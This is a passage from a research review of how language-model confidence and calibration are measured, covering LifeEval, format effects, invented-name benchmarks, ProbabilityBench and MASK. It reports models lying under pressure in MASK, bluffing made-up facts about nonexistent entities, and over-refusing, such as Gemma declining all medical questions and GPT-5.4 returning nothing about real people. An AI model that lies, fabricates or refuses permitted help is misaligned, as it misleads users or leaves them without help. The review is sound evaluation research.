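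Merkle concluded that the effect can't be used to distinguish good judges from bad ones. This is true of its presence, but too strong a claim about its size. A perfect judge shows the effect only because of sampling error, so it almost disappears when the tests are long and really do differ in difficulty. Language models can answer thousands of questions, and a steep slope on that many is a real failure to adjust. The dispute about causes also matters less for comparing a model's results in medicine and law than it did to psychologists, because an artefact distorts the comparison just as much as a real bias.

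### LifeEval

Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, gave 11 models from 2024 and 2025 the same six sets of questions and asked for a stated confidence each time. Overall, the models were 88% confident and 79% accurate. Those figures depend on how one weights the sets; counting each set equally gives about 80% and 73%. These are the averages over the 11 models:

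| Question set | Task | Accuracy | Confidence | Overconfidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SciQ | Science trivia | 96% | 91% | −5 points |
| SAT-EN | Reading comprehension | 94% | 82% | −12 points |
| BoolQ | True-or-false trivia | 82% | 92% | +10 points |
| LSAT-AR | Logic puzzles | 59% | 84% | +25 points |
| LifeEval | Predicting lifespans | 53% | 61% | +7 points |
| HaluEval | Rating supplied answers | 52% | 69% | +17 points |

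The models were underconfident on the two easiest sets and most overconfident on the logic puzzles, as the hard-easy effect predicts. But the sets also differ in subject, format and number of answer options. In HaluEval, the models rated answers that the prompt presented as their own. About half of these were deliberately false, so the 52% is the share of true answers and doesn't measure knowledge the way scores on the other sets do.

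The logic puzzles show how misleading overconfidence scores can be when a test is harder for some models than for others. Four models got at least 95% right and the other seven got between 29% and 45%. GPT-4o was overconfident by 50 points and OpenAI's o3 was underconfident by 15, a difference of about 65 points. Their stated confidence differed by only 4 points (86% and 82%), and nearly all the rest of the difference came from their accuracy.

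Michael and colleagues built LifeEval to vary difficulty alone. A typical question asks how old an American man who has lived to at least 25 will be when he dies. The model gives an age and the probability that this guess is within 5 years of the truth. Other questions change the person's sex, the minimum age or the margin, which is 1, 5, 10 or 20 years.

Nobody has to wait for the man to die, because US government life tables give the true probability that a guess falls within the margin. For a guess *g* and a margin *r*, it is

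P = Σ S(i) × q(i), for every age i from g − r to g + r

Here q(i) is the chance that someone who reaches age *i* dies at that age, and S(i) is the chance of surviving from the minimum age *a* to age *i*:

S(i) = (1 − q(a)) × (1 − q(a+1)) × … × (1 − q(i−1))

For example, if 60% of men aged 25 reach 78, and 5% of those die at 78, then age 78 adds 3 percentage points to P. For a guess of 78 with a margin of 5 years, P is the sum of the contributions from ages 73 to 83.

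This design removes one problem with the human research. The score is a true probability rather than a count of right answers, so luck can't raise accuracy and lower overconfidence together. The ends of the scale can still affect the errors, since a true probability near 10% leaves more room for errors above it than below.

With a margin of one year, the models were 34.2% confident on average and the true probability was 9.6%. With a margin of 20 years, they were 80.5% confident and the true probability was 92.0%. A line through these two points, with confidence plotted against true probability, has a slope of 0.56, not far from the invented rule.

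Models varied widely around the average. Michael and colleagues measured a question's difficulty as one minus the probability that the best possible guess is correct, and estimated how fast each model's overconfidence rose with difficulty. A coefficient of 0 means that confidence falls as much as difficulty rises, and 1 means that confidence doesn't change with difficulty. The coefficient averaged 0.17 for the five reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem before answering, and 0.73 for the six ordinary chat models. However, Gemini 2.5 Flash, which the study counted as a chat model, had a coefficient of 0.19. The two groups also differ in model size and developer, so reasoning may not be the cause of the gap.

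| Model | Type | LifeEval score | Mean confidence | Hard-easy coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Reasoning | 54.0% | 49.8% | 0.33 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | Reasoning | 54.5% | 53.1% | 0.18 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Reasoning | 54.4% | 57.2% | 0.05 |
| GPT-4o | Chat | 54.5% | 59.8% | 0.60 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Chat | 48.4% | 59.9% | 0.94 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Chat | 53.5% | 72.0% | 0.87 |
| Claude Haiku 3 | Chat | 53.0% | 79.8% | 1.00 |

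Ten of the 11 models scored between 53.0% and 54.5%, close to the 56.8% that perfect guesses would earn, while mean confidence ranged from about 50% to 80%. Differences in knowledge, as measured by accuracy, can't explain that spread in confidence. Haiku 3's guesses were almost as good as Sonnet 3.7's, but it was 27 points more confident.

Knowledge of how widely ages at death vary might explain some of it, since a model can know that 78 is a good guess without knowing the spread, and its confidence should depend on both. Some models had also memorised the life tables. Michael and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4 look for signs of this in the models' written reasoning. It found strong evidence in about 71% of the answers from DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, but almost none in those from Sonnet 3.7 or Haiku 3, so recall of the tables doesn't account for the difference between Sonnet 3.7 and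 Haiku 3. On the answers with no sign of memorisation, the average coefficients were about the same as before.

A model that is confident on LifeEval may not be confident on other question sets. Haiku 3 had the highest confidence of all the models on LifeEval but the lowest on reading comprehension (68%, with 88% of its answers right). Sonnet 4 had the lowest confidence on LifeEval and the highest on HaluEval. Haiku 3's problem seems to be that its confidence barely changes with difficulty, not that it is overconfident in general.

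o3's caution is the best candidate for a general disposition in these data. On science trivia, all five reasoning models got 97% or 98% right, but o3 was 83% confident while the other four were between 92% and 95%. It was also the least confident of the five on true-or-false trivia and reading comprehension, again with similar accuracy. On LifeEval, though, its confidence was similar to that of the other reasoning models. o3 also ran at a different sampling temperature from the rest, because OpenAI doesn't let users change o3's temperature.

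### Same questions, different format

Another way to change a question's difficulty is to add answer choices. In *Mind the Confidence Gap*, Chhikara (2025) asked nine models the same factual questions twice, first without options and then with the right answer listed alongside three plausible wrong ones. On SimpleQA, a deliberately hard set of short factual questions, the options raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 35% to 73% and cut its expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.45 to 0.04.

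The hard-easy effect probably explains most of this dramatic apparent improvement in self-knowledge. ECE is never smaller than the gap between mean confidence and overall accuracy, so GPT-4o's mean confidence was roughly 80% at most without the options and about 73% with them. Accuracy rose by 38 points, while mean confidence may have hardly changed. On the much easier TriviaQA questions, the options raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 90% to 96% and its ECE slightly, from 0.07 to 0.08. The experiment can't show for certain that the hard-easy effect is responsible, because the options change more than difficulty. They also allow lucky guesses and may lead the model to use alternatives it would otherwise have left out.

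Xu, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?*, kept the questions and their difficulty fixed and changed when the model rated itself. They used human data from Moore and Healy (2008), whose participants estimated their own scores on ten-question quizzes. The models took multiple-choice questions in physics, chemistry and biology at high-school, college and expert level. The models' confidence followed difficulty less closely than people's did. However, the original quizzes were unavailable, so the models and the people answered different questions.

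Xu and colleagues suspected that producing an answer interferes with judging it. In *answer-free confidence estimation*, the model sees ten questions and estimates how many it could get right, without answering any. A separate prompt then asks for the answers. The fairest comparison is with a prompt that has the model answer ten questions and then estimate its score, because this also asks for one number per ten questions. These are the average ECEs over the nine combinations of subject and level, in percentage points:

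| Model | Rates each answer | Answers ten, then estimates score | Estimates score without answering |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 23.2 | 17.9 | 13.2 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 33.2 | 38.7 | 13.8 |
| Llama 3 70B | 27.0 | 24.7 | 14.5 |

(Xu and colleagues credit GPT-4o with a 58% reduction from the first column to the last, but their figures for the individual subjects show that this was Claude's. GPT-4o's was 43%.)

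Leaving out the answers helped all three models, Claude the most. The gain came mainly on hard questions, where lower confidence is nearly always an improvement. On college biology, where Llama got 90% right, the answer-free method made it underconfident and raised its ECE from 1.4 to 17.1 points. Only GPT-4o's confidence became clearly more sensitive to difficulty. In *Categorical Confidence*, Fischhoff, MacGregor and Lichtenstein (1983) had a similar worry about methods for reducing overconfidence in people. The few that worked seemed to lead participants to give different answers without improving their sense of how much they knew.

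In a smaller test on 100 SimpleQA questions, GPT-4o expected to get 78% right when it estimated its score after answering, and 25% when it estimated without answering. Its actual score was 36% in both cases, so with the same knowledge and the same questions, it was overconfident by 42 points or underconfident by 11, depending on the timing of the estimate.

### Are weaker models more overconfident?

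In 1999 the psychologists Justin Kruger and David Dunning reported that people with little skill at a task tend to overestimate their ability. Ghosh and Panday (2026) concluded in *The Dunning-Kruger Effect in Large Language Models* that models show a similar pattern. They asked four models 1,500 questions from each of four benchmarks and requested a confidence score from 0 to 100 with every answer.

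| Model | Accuracy | Mean confidence | Overconfidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 80.9% | 99.5% | 18.6 points |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 75.4% | 86.0% | 10.6 points |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 70.9% | 97.9% | 27.0 points |
| Kimi K2 | 23.3% | 95.7% | 72.4 points |

The correlation of −0.98 between accuracy and overconfidence in this table is weaker support than it looks, because overconfidence is confidence minus accuracy. If all four models had stated 95% confidence every time, the correlation would have been −1. Accuracy and confidence are almost uncorrelated (−0.08), and Kimi K2, the least accurate model, was less confident than either Gemini model.

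The pattern also depends almost entirely on Kimi K2. Among the other three models, the most accurate was more overconfident than the second most accurate. Kimi K2's scores are suspicious because it got 6.6% right on HellaSwag, where each question has four options and random guessing would get 25%. The scoring program failing to read many of its answers is a more likely explanation than the model knowing so little.

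The confidence data also have problems. Ghosh and Panday report that Haiku 4.5's confidence had a standard deviation of 41.0 and take this as a sign that the model adjusted its confidence well to difficulty. But with a mean of 86 on a scale from 0 to 100, the standard deviation can't be higher than about 35. Gemini 2.5 Pro's figure of 16.1 is also impossible, since the limit at its mean is about 7. Either some of the recorded values were off the scale or the calculation was wrong.

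The logic puzzles in Michael and colleagues' study give a better picture of how weak models behave. The seven low scorers averaged 37% accuracy and 78% confidence, and the four high scorers averaged 96% and 94%. The weaker models' stated confidence was only 16 points lower, although their accuracy was 59 points lower. They adjusted too little, which the ordinary hard-easy effect already describes.

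A sound test of the Dunning-Kruger claim would need many more than four models and a manual check that the program had read their answers correctly. It would also have to compare weak and strong models at equal accuracy, by giving the weak ones easier questions. Otherwise, a model that always states 95% will look more overconfident the less it knows. This happens even if accuracy is measured on one half of the questions and overconfidence on the other, because the split only removes luck that affects both measurements. If every model got about 70% right and the weak ones were still more overconfident, or their confidence separated right answers from wrong ones less well, they would be worse at judging what they know, in addition to knowing less.

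### Comparing domains at equal difficulty

The same idea suggests comparing a model's confidence on medical and legal questions that it answers equally accurately, but the questions can still differ in other ways. Juslin and colleagues matched hand-picked and random samples of questions in their human data, so that people averaged 65% correct on both. Overconfidence was 10 points on the hand-picked samples and 5 on the random ones. Matching accuracy did not make the samples equivalent, because some hard questions are obscure and others are misleading. If a medical exam contains more misleading questions than a law exam, matching will leave a difference in confidence that looks like a special disposition towards medicine.

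Matching also reintroduces chance. When medicine is harder than law for a model, the matched sets have to contain medical questions on which it did unusually well and legal questions on which it did unusually badly. Some of those results were due to chance, so the model's scores on the two sets will diverge again when it answers them a second time. Question sets matched for one model are also rarely matched for another. On the logic puzzles, o3 would need much harder questions to score at GPT-4o's level, so the two models would no longer be taking the same test.

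Another option is to keep all the questions and add accuracy to the regression as a *covariate*, a variable whose influence the analysis tries to subtract. This works only if overconfidence falls with accuracy at the same rate in every group being compared. Juslin and colleagues rejected the method for their data because the rate was 0.72 for hand-picked questions and 0.53 for random ones. Models differ far more, with LifeEval coefficients from 0.05 to 1.00. Giving each model its own rate solves this problem, but the ranking of the models then depends on the difficulty at which one compares them. A model that states 80% confidence at every difficulty level, as Haiku 3 roughly did, is overconfident by 70 points on the hardest LifeEval questions and underconfident by 12 on the easiest.

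The covariate is also measured with error, especially when each domain has few questions, so the regression subtracts too little. If a model gets 85% to 95% right on every legal topic and 40% to 60% on every medical one, the accuracy ranges don't overlap, and the regression has to extrapolate to predict how the model would behave on easy medical questions and hard legal ones.

A shared scale of difficulty would avoid relying on each model's own accuracy. The usual scales, which come from human judgement (such as school levels) or another model's ratings, don't match very well how hard the questions are for the models being tested. For example, Claude 3 Sonnet got 49% of Xu and colleagues' high-school physics questions right and 52% of the college ones. Averaging the results of many models works no better when the same questions are easy for some models and hard for others. Average accuracy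 on the logic puzzles was 59%, which would make them moderately hard, but they were easy for four of the models and very hard for the other seven.

LifeEval's scale doesn't have this weakness, because the life tables fix the difficulty of each question before any model answers it. A few other benchmarks have known probabilities, but nothing comparable exists for most medical or legal questions. For example, no table gives the best achievable chance of choosing the right diet for a patient with pancreatic cancer.

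## Benchmarks that control what each model knows

When researchers can't determine a question's difficulty in advance, as they can with LifeEval's tables, they can try to control what the model knows instead. If two models know equally little about a question and one sounds much surer, knowledge can't explain the difference. But every way of controlling knowledge also restricts the questions, sometimes to ones no user would ask.

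### Sorting questions by what a model recalls

The most direct method is to ask a model the same question many times. *When to Trust Context* (2025) puts a few randomly chosen example questions and answers before each attempt, so that the result doesn't depend on a single prompt. It then sorts facts by the share of attempts that the model gets right:

| Class | Share of attempts right |
|---|---|
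| Highly known | 85% or more |
| Maybe known | 30% to 85% |
| Weakly known | above 0%, below 30% |
| Unknown | 0% |

In one case, a model gave the right answer in 28 of 32 attempts (87.5%), so the fact counts as highly known.

The next step is to compare confidence within a class. A model that generally sounds sure should state high confidence on unknown questions in both medicine and law. Accuracy is zero in both groups, so differences in accuracy can't distort the comparison.

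The "unknown" class mixes false beliefs with ignorance, though. On each of 77 medical questions, Gemma 2 chose the same wrong option every time, which looks like a false belief. Another model might give a different wrong answer at each attempt. Both score zero, but only the second model's answers show any sign of ignorance. Chance also affects the sorting. A fact that a model recalls 10% of the time has a 3% chance of never appearing in 32 attempts, and a 19% chance of never appearing in 16.

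The model has to answer every time for the sorting to work, because abstaining isn't the same as not knowing. *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* (2025) took true-or-false questions on which models had chosen "unknown" and asked them again without that option. If a model knows a share α of the answers and guesses the rest, its accuracy is

P = α + (1 − α) ÷ 2, so α = 2P − 1

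Accuracy ranged from 52.5% to 83.4% across six combinations of model and dataset, so α is between about 5% and 67%. Overall, the models knew the answer to about 32% of the questions.

This affects how to read the clearest contrast between two models with apparently equal knowledge. *KGHaluBench* (2026) tests models' knowledge of entities in a knowledge graph, and Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B each described 38.80% of the entities correctly. Llama gave wrong answers on 30.00% and abstained on the remaining 31%, while Gemma gave wrong answers on 58.67% and abstained on fewer than 3%. Of the questions each model didn't answer correctly, Llama gave a wrong answer instead of abstaining on 49% and Gemma on 96%. Abstention leaderboards call this figure the hallucination rate. A difference this large probably reflects disposition. But Llama may have abstained on some questions it could have answered,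 in which case it has more knowledge than Gemma and the two models aren't matched.

Researchers can also use the results of repeated sampling without sorting them into classes. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) ran GPT-4o 20 times on 1,000 answerable questions and turned the results into a difficulty score from 0 to 1. It then modelled the chance of abstaining as a logistic function of confidence and difficulty. This estimates how confident a model must be before it will answer, after adjusting for the question's difficulty. The score measures difficulty for GPT-4o, so other models would need their own scores.

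### Unknown questions differ between models

The main weakness of sorting is that strong and weak models fail different questions. In a hypothetical example, two models answer 100 questions, 90 about ordinary facts and 10 about popular misconceptions. Both state 40% confidence when they don't know an ordinary fact and 90% when they repeat a misconception.

| | Strong model fails | Weak model fails | Confidence on failed questions |
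|---|---|---|---|
| 90 ordinary facts | 5 | 50 | 40% |
| 10 misconceptions | 10 | 10 | 90% |
| All 100 questions | 15 | 60 | Strong model 73%, weak model 48% |

The strong model seems 25 points worse at admitting ignorance than the other model, although both have the same disposition. It has learned most of the ordinary facts, so two-thirds of its remaining errors are misconceptions. A single model can also seem worse at admitting ignorance in one domain than in another if one exam's questions are more misleading, as can happen when questions are matched on accuracy.

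One solution is to compare the models only on questions that both fail. If the strong model's 15 failures are all among the weak model's 60, both average 73% on those 15 and the false difference disappears. However, results on those 15 questions are weak evidence about the other 45 that the weak model fails. The strong model knows the answers to those 45, so its responses don't show how it would behave if it didn't. With ten models, the questions that all of them fail may include little except the benchmark's most misleading ones.

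Abstention causes a similar problem, because a model that abstains more often usually answers an easier set of questions. *Can a Model Catch Its Own Hallucinations for Free?* (2026) compared training methods on 700 factual questions and allowed for this by matching *coverage*, the share of questions the model answers. It adjusted one method's abstention threshold until coverage was about the same under both methods, then compared how many answers were wrong. This makes the comparison fairer, but the two models may still answer different questions.

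### Does confidence fall when knowledge does?

Another approach is to compare models that differ greatly in knowledge and see whether their confidence differs as much. In *Self-Aware Knowledge Probing*, Kissling, Merdjanovska and Akbik (2026) tested 29 models on 7,731 facts, such as where a person died. For each fact, they wrote one sentence per candidate answer ("Balach Marri died in Afghanistan", "Balach Marri died in Iran") and calculated the probability the model assigned to each sentence. They used the largest of these probabilities, after rescaling, as the model's confidence.

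OPT-125M, a very small model, got 15.6% of the facts right and had a calibration error of 0.299. Gemma-7B got 62.4% right and had an error of 0.077. (The measure is a version of ECE with an equal number of answers in each bin.) Models were consistently overconfident by this method, so the error is roughly mean confidence minus accuracy, which implies a mean confidence of about 46% for OPT-125M and 70% for Gemma-7B. Accuracy was 47 points higher for Gemma-7B, but confidence was only about 25 points higher. This is the hard-easy effect again, with the questions fixed and the models changing. It is compatible with Kissling and colleagues' conclusion that larger models are better calibrated mainly because they are right more often, and not because their confidence is better aligned.

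Another comparison used pairs of models with similar accuracy. GPT-2 Large and RoBERTa-large got 21.5% and 21.1% right, but their Brier scores were 0.163 and 0.278. The Brier score is the average squared difference between confidence and the result, counting a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0, so lower is better. In this pair and five others, the model with the lower Brier score was trained to predict the next word, and the other was trained to fill in blanks.

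This apparent difference in disposition between models with equal knowledge may come from the measurement. A model that fills in blanks doesn't assign a probability to a whole sentence, so the researchers had to construct one by hiding each word in turn. Kissling and colleagues think this is the main cause of the gap.

In *Knowledgeless Language Models*, Cohen, Lechtenbörger and colleagues (2026) deliberately trained models to know less. They built pairs of models with the same architecture and training text, except that for one model in each pair they replaced the names of people, places and organisations with placeholders. This model could learn grammar and reasoning but few facts about named things. A standard model with 1.7 billion parameters answered 34.7% of a set of factual questions correctly from memory, while its "knowledgeless" counterpart answered 3.9% correctly.

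The knowledgeless models also had better confidence scores. With the largest training set, ECE was 0.076 against 0.104 for the standard model, and AUROC was 0.806 against 0.768. But these figures come from questions that included a passage to read, and the knowledgeless models were more accurate on tasks of that kind, so some of the improvement in ECE may come from higher accuracy. The result suggests that a model with fewer memorised facts relies more on the passage it is given. Measuring confidence on the questions answered from memory would be more useful for separating disposition from knowledge. If the knowledgeless model were as confident at 3.9% accuracy as the standard model at 34.7%, its confidence would not depend on what it knew.

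### Invented names and later events

No model can know the date of a battle that never happened. Any date it gives is made up, so researchers don't need an answer key, and the correct response is the same for every model.

Jung and Gonen (2026) generated about 62,000 names of this kind for *PhantomBench*. They made technical terms by blending parts of real words and substituting the results into real terms. For example, they blended "enteric" and "macromolecule" into "entermolecule", then changed "nuclear chemistry" to "entermolecule chemistry". They named events, conferences and similar entities by combining a common pattern with a rarer phrase, as in "Battle for Wagner". They then searched a collection of more than 2.3 trillion tokens of text and discarded every name that appeared in it. A second language model judged whether the tested model abstained in each reply.

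The questions either asked whether the thing existed or took its existence for granted. The table shows how often models treated invented terms as real:

| Model | Asked whether the term exists | Asked what the term means |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 8B | 5% | 9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 14% | 26% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3% | 35% |
| GPT-OSS 20B, low reasoning | 4% | 55% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 33% | 87% |

Gemini 2.5 Pro recognised nearly all the terms as invented when asked directly, yet gave meanings for a third of them. Lack of knowledge can't explain this, because the model and the terms were the same in both columns. The wording of the question changed how readily the model answered. A study using only questions about whether things exist would miss most of the bluffing.

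Even so, invented names don't hold knowledge completely fixed. A model that knows many real diseases can more easily notice that a name isn't one of them. A high refusal rate can also have an unrelated cause. *HalluLens* (2025) tested invented animals, plants, bacteria and medicines, and found that Llama-3.1-405B accepted an average of 11.48% of them as real, while Mistral-7B accepted 94.74%. Gemma models accepted none of the invented medicines, but only because they refused to give any medical advice, so their scores on medicines aren't evidence of good judgement.

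Models may also avoid inventing facts by being cautious about everything. Jung and Gonen found that the models that refused the most invented names also tended to abstain more on common, real names. *Beyond Questions* (Giordano and Razniewski, 2026) found signs of this in a newer model. They asked a model for all the facts it knew about 100 invented entities and told it to return an empty list for anything it didn't know.

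| Model | Invented entities with made-up facts | Made-up facts in total |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 22 of 100 | 213 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 43 of 100 | 1,944 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 91 of 100 | 617 |

GPT-5.4 was the most restrained, but it also returned an empty list for 32 of 100 real people, all of whom have Wikipedia articles. It did so for at most 16 entities in each of the other nine subject areas. Giordano and Razniewski suspect that safety training made it reluctant to discuss people, which would be a domain-specific disposition unrelated to knowledge. The ranking in the table also depends on the measure. Llama bluffed on about twice as many entities as DeepSeek, but DeepSeek made up three times as many facts.

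Researchers can also ask about events that happened after a model's training data ends, which the model can't answer from memory. These questions are more natural than ones about entermolecule chemistry, but a model can often guess the answer. The favourite usually wins an election, and most chief executives keep their jobs from one year to the next, so moderate confidence may be justified. The cut-off date is also often vague, because later stages of training can include newer text. The questions also go out of date, because the next version of the model may have been trained on the answers. Questions about invented entities can have the same problem. For example, Giordano and Razniewski's list includes the iPhone 19 Pro, which Apple may one day sell.

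### From invented names to obscure facts

Few users ask about things that don't exist, but some ask about real, obscure ones, such as rare diseases and minor court cases. The value of these benchmarks therefore depends on whether a model that declines to answer questions about invented things is also more likely to admit ignorance about obscure real ones.

Jung and Gonen tested this by comparing how often eight models abstained on invented names, rare names (at most 15 appearances in their text collection) and common names (at least 500). Each of the 64 data points was one model's abstention rate on one type of question, for either terms or entities. Abstention on invented names had a correlation of 0.755 with abstention on rare names, but only 0.322 with abstention on common names.

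A correlation of 0.755 is fairly strong, but it's weaker evidence about models than its size suggests, because the 64 points come from only eight models and some of the correlation may reflect the questions. If every model abstains more when asked for a date than for a meaning, the two abstention rates will rise and fall together even if the models rank differently on each. The test also didn't establish whether each model knew the rare names, so some of the abstentions may have been unnecessary.

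*HalluHard* (2026) compared questions about invented and obscure real items more directly, using the same templates for both. The items were artworks and research papers. The real ones were works by lesser-known artists shown in local galleries and papers with fewer than 50 citations. Each category had 50 questions. Models tended to abstain on the invented items but struggled with the real ones. The suggested explanation is that an invented painting leaves no trace in the training data, while an obscure real one leaves a faint trace that makes a guess seem worthwhile without providing enough information to answer correctly.

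Both results can be true. A correlation measures whether models keep their order, while the *HalluHard* comparison measures how much they bluff. Suppose one model refuses 95% of questions about invented names and 60% of questions about obscure real ones it doesn't know, and another refuses 50% and 20%. The order is the same, but both models are much less honest about real things than their scores on invented names suggest. Invented names are therefore reasonable for ranking models but poor for estimating how often users will get made-up answers.

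*HalluHard* also found little sign that bluffing varied between arts, geography, history, research and science. This is consistent with a general disposition, but 50 questions per category are too few to rule out moderate differences. Reasoning had no consistent effect. GPT-5.2 abstained more with reasoning on, especially on obscure items, while DeepSeek's models tended to abstain less.

Counting abstentions can also miss errors within them. Jung and Gonen checked 64 replies in which a model had declined to answer about an invented name, and 11 still contained false information about something related.

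### Questions with a known probability

Researchers can calculate the right level of confidence exactly if they write the rules of a simulated world themselves. *ProbabilityBench* (Dai, Tang and colleagues, 2026) does this for three worlds, in which a model has to predict whether a conference will accept a paper, predict whether a company will default on its debts, or detect whether an AI worker is leaking a secret.

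The third world has the simplest mathematics. The secret is a single letter. The worker files a report under a name of 16 random letters, and half the time it hides the secret by writing it over one of them. The type of report determines which position it uses. The model sees the 16 letters and a clue, for example that the secret lies between *a* and *h*. Suppose the letter at the relevant position is *h*. If the worker hid the secret, each of the eight letters in the range was equally likely to appear there, so the chance of an *h* was 1/8. If the worker hid nothing, the chance was 1/26. The two cases were equally likely beforehand, so

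P(hidden) = (1/8) ÷ (1/8 + 1/26) = 26/34 ≈ 0.765

If the letter is outside the range, the probability is zero.

To score a model, Dai and colleagues compare its stated probability *q* with the true probability *p* by means of the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence*:

KL = p × ln(p ÷ q) + (1 − p) × ln[(1 − p) ÷ (1 − q)]

The score is zero only when *q* equals *p*. With a true probability of 0.765, an estimate of 95% scores 0.20 and an estimate of 50% scores 0.15. As in LifeEval, the actual outcome doesn't enter the calculation, so luck doesn't affect the score.

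Sixteen models saw 25 past cases with their outcomes and then judged new ones. GPT-5.6 Terra had the lowest average divergence on conference papers, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 had the lowest in the other two worlds. The best model depended on the domain, even though every model had the same information.

In a smaller test, Dai and colleagues varied the number of past cases. On conference papers, going from none to 50 improved the average score of Jev, a model built to output probabilities, from 0.248 to 0.203 (lower is better), but worsened GPT-5.6 Luna's from 0.199 to 0.411. About 24% of the papers are accepted, and according to the published figures for that world, a model that answered 24% every time would score about 0.36, which is better than Luna's score with 50 cases.

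The benchmark has several limits as a test of disposition. The KL divergence doesn't distinguish overconfidence from underconfidence, so a model that always exaggerates and one that always hedges can have the same score. The case descriptions also follow fixed templates. More seriously, the true probability is what an ideal reader who has worked out the rules would state. A model that hasn't worked them out should be less sure, and how well it works them out again depends on knowledge and skill.

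The uncertainty in these worlds also differs from the kind that matters for medical advice. In ProbabilityBench, the doubt comes from facts that the case description leaves out. For the patient with pancreatic cancer, the right diet is known, so the doubt should come from the gap in what the model has learned. *Beyond "I Don't Know"* (2026) points out that existing methods for deciding when to abstain don't distinguish between a question that lacks information and a model that lacks knowledge. A model could handle one kind of uncertainty well and the other badly.

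*Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026) gives the model the probability that its answer is right, so the model does not have to estimate it. On 50 questions, the prompt includes the model's earlier answer, a stated probability between 20% and 95% that this answer is right, and a scoring rule with a threshold of 50%, 75% or 90%. The model then either gives the answer or abstains. A model that follows the rule should answer when the stated probability is above the threshold, whether the question is about medicine or law. If it also answers below the threshold in every domain, it has a general tendency to answer too readily. However, the model may not accept the stated probability, and its own confidence in the answer may still influence its choice.

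### Comparing a statement with a belief

The MASK benchmark, which tests for lying, controls for knowledge by scoring what a model says against the model's own belief. Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, wrote 1,500 examples, each about a fact such as the US poverty rate in 2020. The test has three steps:

1. A prompt puts the model in a situation that rewards a false statement, for example writing publicity for an organisation that the truth would embarrass.
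2. In separate conversations, neutral questions ask the model for the same fact three times. For yes-or-no facts, two further questions approach it indirectly. If the answers agree, they count as the model's belief.
3. A second language model extracts the claim from each reply. A statement that contradicts the belief is a lie. Comparing the belief with the truth gives the model's accuracy.

Across 27 models, the rank correlation between accuracy and the amount of computing power used in training was 0.87. For honesty, defined as the share of examples without a lie, it was −0.60. Larger models were more accurate but not more honest. Some individual results show how far the two can come apart:

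| Model | Accuracy | Explicitly honest | Lied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 82.2% | 47.6% | 26.6% |
| Grok 2 | 72.5% | 14.2% | 63.0% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 72.1% | 21.6% | 28.0% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 23.0% | 13.9% | 13.1% |

Grok 2 and Llama 3.1 405B had almost the same accuracy, but Grok 2 lied more than twice as often.

The negative correlation doesn't mean that small models are especially honest. Llama 3.2 1B lied least of the four, but in 73% of the examples it either evaded the question or had no consistent belief to contradict. When it was clearly either honest or lying, it lied about half the time, more often than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The negative correlation weakened when Ren and colleagues excluded cases where a model had no belief, and disappeared when they also ran each prompt ten times and counted a model as lying if it lied even once. The data therefore support the claim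 that greater size doesn't make models more honest, but only weakly support the claim that it makes them less honest.

MASK shows that a disposition can be separated from knowledge, but it measures lying rather than overconfidence. A model that lies in MASK has a consistent belief and is pressured to contradict it. An overconfident model usually errs without such pressure, as Google's AI Overviews did when they recommended the wrong diet. The two problems may also have different remedies. Telling two small Llama models to be honest reduced their lying somewhat, but a model can't disclose errors it doesn't detect.

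MASK also sets aside the cases that matter most for research on uncertainty, the questions on which an honest model should sound unsure. When a model's answers to the neutral questions disagree, the benchmark records "no belief" and can't count any of its answers as a lie. A version of MASK for uncertainty would keep these questions, use the level of agreement as a measure of the model's internal confidence, and compare it with how sure the model sounds in an ordinary reply. That would test the faithful uncertainty that Yona and colleagues propose.

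## Specialist models compared with their general-purpose versions

Researchers can compare a general model with a version trained further in one subject, such as medicine, instead of choosing questions on which models know equally little. If both models answer the same questions, any difference in their answers or confidence should come from the later training.

Comparisons between models that don't share a base have given contradictory results. *Confidence Calibration for Multimodal LLMs* (2026) tested models on questions about medical images. The medical model LLaVA-1.5-med-7B had an average ECE of 44%, compared with 28% for the general model Molmo-7B, which suggested that training on medical data may harm calibration. *Fact or Guesswork?* (2025) tested text models on judgements about medical facts and found the medical ones better calibrated overall, although Meditron-7B was overconfident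 in the middle of the range. In both studies, the results could come from any difference in how the models were built or trained.

Shared questions also allow *paired tests*, which remove the effect of question difficulty. McNemar's test compares two models' accuracy using only the questions that exactly one of them gets right. If the models are equally accurate, each should get about half of these right. For measures such as ECE, a *paired bootstrap* draws a random sample of the questions, with repeats allowed, and recalculates the measure for both models on that sample. Repeating this thousands of times gives a range of plausible differences between the models.

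Even when a specialist model is compared with its own base model, the choice of prompt can favour one of them. *Medical Adaptation of Large Language and Vision-Language Models* (2024) compared medical models with their bases and found that choosing a prompt that suited only the medical model, and skipping statistical tests, exaggerated the benefit of medical training. A later version, *The Limited Impact of Medical Adaptation of Large Language and Vision-Language Models* (2024), chose the best prompt for each model separately and found that most of the medical text models did not consistently beat their bases.

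### MedGemma on the Spanish residency exam

Fernandez-de-Retana and colleagues compared Gemma-3-27B with MedGemma-27B on 1,552 questions from the 2018 to 2025 Spanish residency exams. They measured confidence as the largest token probability among the four options.

| | Gemma-3-27B | MedGemma-27B | Difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 75.8% | 73.5% | −2.3 points (−4.3 to −0.4) |
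| Mean confidence | 98.8% | 94.1% | −4.7 points |
| Overconfidence | 23.0 points | 20.6 points | −2.4 points |
| ECE | 0.23 | 0.21 | −0.026 (−0.045 to −0.005) |
| AUROC | 0.80 | 0.80 | +0.002 (−0.025 to +0.028) |

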